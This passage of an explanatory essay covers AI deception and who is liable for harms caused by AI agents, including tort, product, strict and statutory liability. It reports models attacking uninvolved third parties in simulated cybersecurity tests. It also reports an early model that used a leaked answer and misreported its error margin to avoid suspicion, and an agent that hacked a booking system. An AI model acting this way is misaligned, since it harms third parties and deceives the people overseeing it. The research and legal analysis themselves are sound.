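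Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) make a different objection, that a language model plays roles. If it plays a dishonest engineer, the beliefs and intentions belong to the character, just as Iago's belong to Iago and not to the actor. Mythos 5 was taking part in a hacking exercise and may have been playing a hacker, since its training data presumably contained many stories about them.

An actor who plays Iago deceives nobody in the theatre, because the audience knows it is watching a play. The maintainers had no warning that they were dealing with a performance. A confidence trickster also plays a role, and deceives people by playing it. So the objection does not rule out that the maintainers were deceived. At most, it changes whether we should say the model or the character deceived them.

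The objection does limit what we can infer from a single run. A different prompt might have produced a different character, so one episode of deception does not show that a model has a lasting tendency to deceive. To find out, researchers have to test the model in many situations. AISI wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a cybersecurity task and could attack an unrelated third party to complete it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the third party in 60 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models did so in between 0 and 1 per cent of theirs.

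If Mythos 5 was playing a character, it adopted that character readily. The figures are less informative about some of the other models. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained the correct statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might therefore behave differently on the real internet, although its attacks were still outside the task.

### Looking inside the model

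Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, and according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. But the newer models were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and AISI says it cannot tell how far this explains the improvement. Researchers cannot tell from the record alone whether a model behaved well because it detected a test or would have behaved well anyway.

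Some researchers therefore study what happens inside models. A common method is to give a model many true and false statements and record its activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. The researchers then train a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether each statement is true. If the probe succeeds with statements it was not trained on, the model's activations contain information about truth.

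That does not make the information a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that a probe might have picked up something that usually goes along with truth, such as whether people find a statement socially acceptable. They also require that the model use the information to produce its answers. A thermometer outside a window contains information about the temperature of the street, but it does not control the heating unless it is connected to the boiler.

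Yang and colleagues (2024) came closer to showing such a connection. They told models either to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements, and found that each of the four combinations produced a distinguishable pattern of activations. In models that could lie, the patterns for true and false statements swapped places in the final layers. When the researchers replaced the activations from lying with those from honest answers, the models answered honestly, so the activations were part of what caused the lies.

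Those models had been instructed to lie, so the experiment does not show that a model will form the aim of misleading someone by itself. It also does not address the listener. Thormann's definition requires the model to represent what its listener believes and how its own words will change that belief. Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models stories in which a character has a true or false belief, and a probe could recover from the activations both what the character believed and what was actually the case.

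Thormann proposes an experiment that would combine these results. Researchers would look for a pattern that represents another agent coming to hold a false belief, and check whether it is active when the model finishes a misleading answer. If disrupting the pattern made the model worse at misleading people, the pattern probably helped cause the deception. In the failed-test case, this could distinguish a model that reports success because it wants the programmer to believe it from one that has only learned to write "passed".

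Anthropic has found suggestive evidence of deception in a model that nobody had told to deceive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's description of Claude Mythos Preview, recounts how an early version accidentally saw the answer to a problem it was supposed to solve. The model submitted the leaked answer but widened the margin of error it reported, so that the result would be "tight but not implausibly tight". Internal patterns that researchers associate with strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. A tool that translates internal activity into words described a strategy of cheating while keeping "plausible deniability".

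This evidence is stronger than a false answer alone, because the model's behaviour, its stated reason and its internal activity all support the same conclusion. It still depends on human interpretation, since people chose the labels for the patterns and a translation tool can overstate their meaning. Anthropic did not see the behaviour in the final version, and was fairly confident that the early version was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursue a hidden goal of its own. That would not make it honest, just as a person who cheats in an exam to please a parent is still trying to mislead the examiner.

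## Who answers for an act that no person intended

Even if researchers could prove that a language model meant to mislead someone, the victim could not collect damages from the model, because it owns nothing. Unless a person or company pays, the victim bears the loss.

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to buy furniture. The agent orders chairs from a small supplier under a contract that lets the hotel cancel for any reason before delivery. It then finds cheaper chairs and cancels the order with a message claiming that a flood has closed the hotel and that the hotel will take the chairs in two months. There has been no flood. The supplier believes the message, stores the chairs and turns down another buyer. When it learns the truth, it has to sell the chairs for $10,000 less. Nobody at the hotel or at the company that developed the agent asked for a false excuse or saw the message.

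The supplier cannot complain about the cancellation, which the contract allowed. Its complaint is about the flood.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
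2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, so they lack that control.
3. The machine cannot take the responsibility itself.
4. Society will not give up such machines.

Some harms will therefore have no responsible party. Matthias leaves the third premise unstated, but without it the machine could be responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting to traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since the sale. It also could not have prevented all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

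Another of his examples, a candle, points to a weakness in the second premise. Matthias says that a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is fully responsible, but that the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Yet the man did not foresee that particular fire and knew only that candles can set fire to things. Similarly, a hotel that lets a language model write to its suppliers can know that such models sometimes make things up, even if it could not have predicted a story about a flood.

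Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts working almost perfectly, does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, and so does not help settle who is responsible. That may be right about blame for a single delay. But a company that knows how often its product fails can decide whether to sell it and set aside money to cover the failures.

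*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, also challenges the second premise. It holds that calling a harm unforeseeable because the exact way it came about was new or obscure, as a developer might, puts responsibility in the wrong place.

### Blame, payment and explanation

Matthias deals with moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Moral blame is the resentment that a victim can justly feel towards a wrongdoer. Legal liability is a duty to pay or accept a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. A duty to explain or repair is separate from both. The hotel can search the agent's logs, tell the supplier what happened and correct the false message, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

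A gap in liability is most plausible for crimes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts alone. Stanciuc also cites the law professor Gabriel Weil, who fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable.

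Convicting nobody can be the right result, since it would be unjust to convict the hotel's manager of fraud for a message she never saw. But somebody has to bear the $10,000 loss. If nobody else does, it falls on the supplier, who had no part in choosing, building or supervising the agent.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reject the first premise for legal purposes. They accept that current programs do not have intentions as humans do, but argue that this should not protect the people who build and use them.

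Ayres and Balkin begin with why the law considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person who made online threats had some awareness of how others would take them. The justices feared that without this requirement, people would be afraid to say things they have a right to say. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

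They propose two rules. First, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, people who design, maintain or use a program should be liable if they acted unreasonably, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Where the law already holds humans to a higher standard, as it does trustees, it should apply that standard when a program does the work.

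These rules could give the supplier different results. Under the presumption, the agent intended the supplier to believe there was a flood, because anyone could foresee that the supplier would. A court could attribute that intention to the hotel, however careful the hotel had been. But the presumption has weak support, because the passage Ayres and Balkin cite covers an actor who knows that a result is certain or nearly certain, not one who only could have foreseen it.

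Under the reasonableness rule, the supplier would have to prove that the hotel or the developer was careless, for example by letting the agent give reasons without checking them against the hotel's records. It would not matter whether the agent had lied or had confused the hotel with another that was flooded. Ayres and Balkin take this approach to defamation. They compare a chatbot that invents crimes to a defective product rather than a reckless journalist, and would ask how its developers chose the training data, tested the model and filtered its output.

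One problem is that the people who would pay damages do have liberties, and a developer that fears lawsuits may stop its chatbot from discussing public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid this, but that flexibility leaves some victims without a remedy. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. If the hotel and the developer both took reasonable care, the supplier loses $10,000.

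The supplier may also struggle to prove what reasonable care is. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that norms of AI safety are still developing. It quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who argues that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the software, as when a driverless car runs a red light. Ayres and Balkin would also judge the choice to use AI. A court could ask why the hotel let an agent compose excuses when a standard cancellation form would have been enough.

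### Treating the system like an employee

Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. Their reasonableness rule does not fully achieve this. If a human buyer at the hotel had invented the flood, the hotel would normally have to pay, even if it had chosen and trained him well, because employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

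If it applied to the agent, the hotel would have to pay the $10,000. The supplier would have to prove only that the agent wronged it while doing the hotel's buying, not that the hotel was careless. The hotel could then try to recover the money under its contract with the developer.

But vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another has committed, and in law a program cannot commit a wrong. If the alleged wrong is fraud, the supplier also has to show that somebody knew the statement was false. It therefore matters whether the agent lied or made a mistake. A human buyer who confused two hotels might have been careless, but he would not have committed fraud.

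In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and would use agency law to attribute that conduct to people or organisations. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they separate a system's legal status from attribution, which "can operate without status". A court could therefore treat the story about the flood as the hotel's deliberate deception without recognising the agent as a legal person. In *Meridian*, the court attributed an employee's actual knowledge to a company, whereas this approach would attribute an AI system's functional intention.

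The supplier would need evidence of that intention, but the hotel and the developer have the logs. A simpler approach would be to ask whether a human buyer who had the same information and sent the same message would have wronged the supplier. German courts similarly imagine a clerk when someone misuses a cash machine.

The comparison with employment is less convincing when the user is a private individual. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. An employer selects its staff, trains them and can watch them work, but this man only made a request. The usual argument for holding him responsible is that he chose to use the agent and stood to gain from it. That seems a good enough reason to make him give up the place, but a weak one for making him pay for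 all the damage from a hack he had no reason to expect. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for companies whose choices contributed to the harm.

### Looking for a defect

Under product liability, the developer is the first to answer for the supplier's loss. The supplier would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. Ayres and Balkin would judge whether a design is defective by a test from American law that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness.

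Suppose that one cancellation in every 1,000 contains a false reason that costs a supplier $10,000, an average loss of $10 per cancellation. The developer could add a check that compares the agent's reasons with the customer's records. If the check prevents 80 per cent of the losses, it saves an average of $8 per cancellation, and suppose it costs $2. Leaving it out would be good evidence of a defective design, whether the false reasons were lies or mistakes.

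The agent could be defective even though it got the hotel cheaper chairs, which a developer might cite as proof that it worked well. A lawnmower that cuts perfectly but throws stones at passers-by is still defective. Matthias would add that some errors are a necessary part of learning and not a flaw in the product. The test allows for such errors, because they count as a defect only if the developer could have reduced them at a reasonable cost.

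The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers software. As corrected by a *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it applies to products put on the market after December 8, 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, so a developer cannot escape liability just by showing that the program learned its bad behaviour after the sale.

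The directive would not help the chair supplier. It covers harm to "natural persons", meaning people, not companies, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. It also excludes purely financial loss, as American product liability law usually does. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, is more promising for the supplier because it refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

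### Paying without fault or defect

Some American proposals would not require a defect either. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If the final law covered financial losses, the supplier would have to prove little more than that the agent had caused the loss. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would impose strict liability only on developers of the most advanced models and only for catastrophic harm, which would exclude a loss of $10,000.

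Such a rule would probably have to come from legislators. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Contrary to one objection, a developer that has to pay whether or not it was careful still gains from extra care, because it pays less when its agent causes fewer losses.

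A compensation fund would pay the supplier without making any particular company liable. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls such schemes a "net", as opposed to the "stick" of ordinary lawsuits and the "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept audits and other safeguards. A fund is compatible with Matthias's whole argument about blame. He noted that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

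But a fund financed equally by all users would charge a careful hotel as much as one whose agent often falsely reports floods. The fund could charge companies with a record of claims more. It would then have to work out whose agent caused each loss, but could still avoid arguments about what anyone intended.

### Duties and punishment for the system itself

One could also deny the third premise and address the law to the AI system. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that highly capable agents could do things that would be illegal if humans did them. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users would benefit, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would impose duties on the agents directly, and developers would not need to translate each statute into code, because language models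 can already read and reason about legal texts.

A law-following agent would have cancelled the order without mentioning a flood, since inventing one might be fraud. If it had lied anyway, it would have broken its own duty, but it would have no money to pay the supplier. The duty could still help the supplier, because if an agent can break the law, the hotel can be vicariously liable for the wrong. A court would then have to decide whether the agent had something equivalent to knowledge that its statement was false.

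O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to impose duties on agents does not require the agents to fear a penalty, because developers can train them to comply and test whether they do before releasing them. How well this works is uncertain. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes attacked even after researchers had told it not to.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered whether the law should punish AI systems. They thought the idea was coherent, since the law already punishes companies, which have no feelings. Convicting a system could express society's condemnation of what it did, and the threat of losing a valuable system could make its developers more careful. But they concluded that these benefits did not justify such a large change, and preferred modest reforms to the criminal law that applies to humans, together with wider civil liability.

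Unlike a company, an AI agent might have no human officeholder whom the law can question, prosecute or replace. Nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through such people, as Shruti Rajagopalan observes in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Deleting the hotel's agent would not give the supplier its $10,000, and fining it would achieve nothing unless somebody had given it money. Legislators could require insurance for every agent, but the cost would then fall on its owner.

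The supplier's position under the main proposals is as follows.

| Proposal | Who pays the $10,000 | What the supplier must prove | Does it matter if the agent "lied"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness rule | The hotel or the developer, if careless | Lack of reasonable care | No |
| Vicarious liability | The hotel | A wrong by the agent while doing the hotel's work | Yes, if the wrong is fraud |
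| Product liability | Usually nobody, because the loss is purely financial | A defect that caused a loss the law covers | Only as evidence of a defect |
| Strict liability, as in Trahan's draft | The developer, if the law covers financial loss | That the agent caused the loss | No |
| Compensation fund | The fund | The loss and its cause | No |
| Duties for the agent | Nobody, unless another rule makes the hotel pay | Breach of the agent's own duty | Yes, if the duty is not to defraud |
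| Punishment of the agent | Nobody | Nothing, since prosecutors bring the case | Yes |

### Laws against blaming the machine

A defendant could try to use Matthias's argument in court by pleading that the system had acted on its own. Air Canada seemed to argue something similar about its chatbot and lost, although no special statute barred the argument. Some legislatures have now barred it by statute.

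The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the concern behind the law was that an autonomous system might look like an independent cause of harm, which can sometimes allow defendants to escape liability.

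The law does not create a new claim, so the chair supplier would still have to prove carelessness or some other wrong. The law expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The hotel could not defend itself by saying that the agent had invented the flood by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen this or that the developer was more to blame.

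The argument about foreseeability is close to the banned plea of autonomy, and a court that accepted it too readily would undo much of the reform. But the plea of autonomy would excuse the hotel no matter how much it knew about the agent. The supplier can answer the argument about foreseeability with evidence that the hotel had read warnings about invented excuses or received earlier complaints.

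JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* contrasts the California law with a Texas statute that took effect the same day and focuses on intentional misconduct. A rule requiring intent would not cover the message about the flood unless the law attributed the agent's aims to the hotel.

Connecticut's ban is narrower. Since October 1, 2026, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) has barred employers accused of discrimination from using automated decision technology as a defence. That technology includes any score or ranking that is a substantial factor in an employment decision, and even a spreadsheet if it materially influences the decision. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results.

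As in California, removing a defence does not prove the claim. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026), an employee will apparently still have to prove that the technology made its decision because of a protected characteristic, such as race or age. That could be hard if even the employer does not know why the program gave someone a low score.

The Connecticut act separately requires employers, from October 1, 2027, to tell applicants before a decision that they use such technology, what kinds of personal data it analyses and how it assesses them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this duty, so an applicant who receives no notice cannot sue over it.

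The employment rules would not help the chair supplier, but the act also set up a working group on AI. One of its tasks is to recommend how to divide liability when AI agents act for small businesses.
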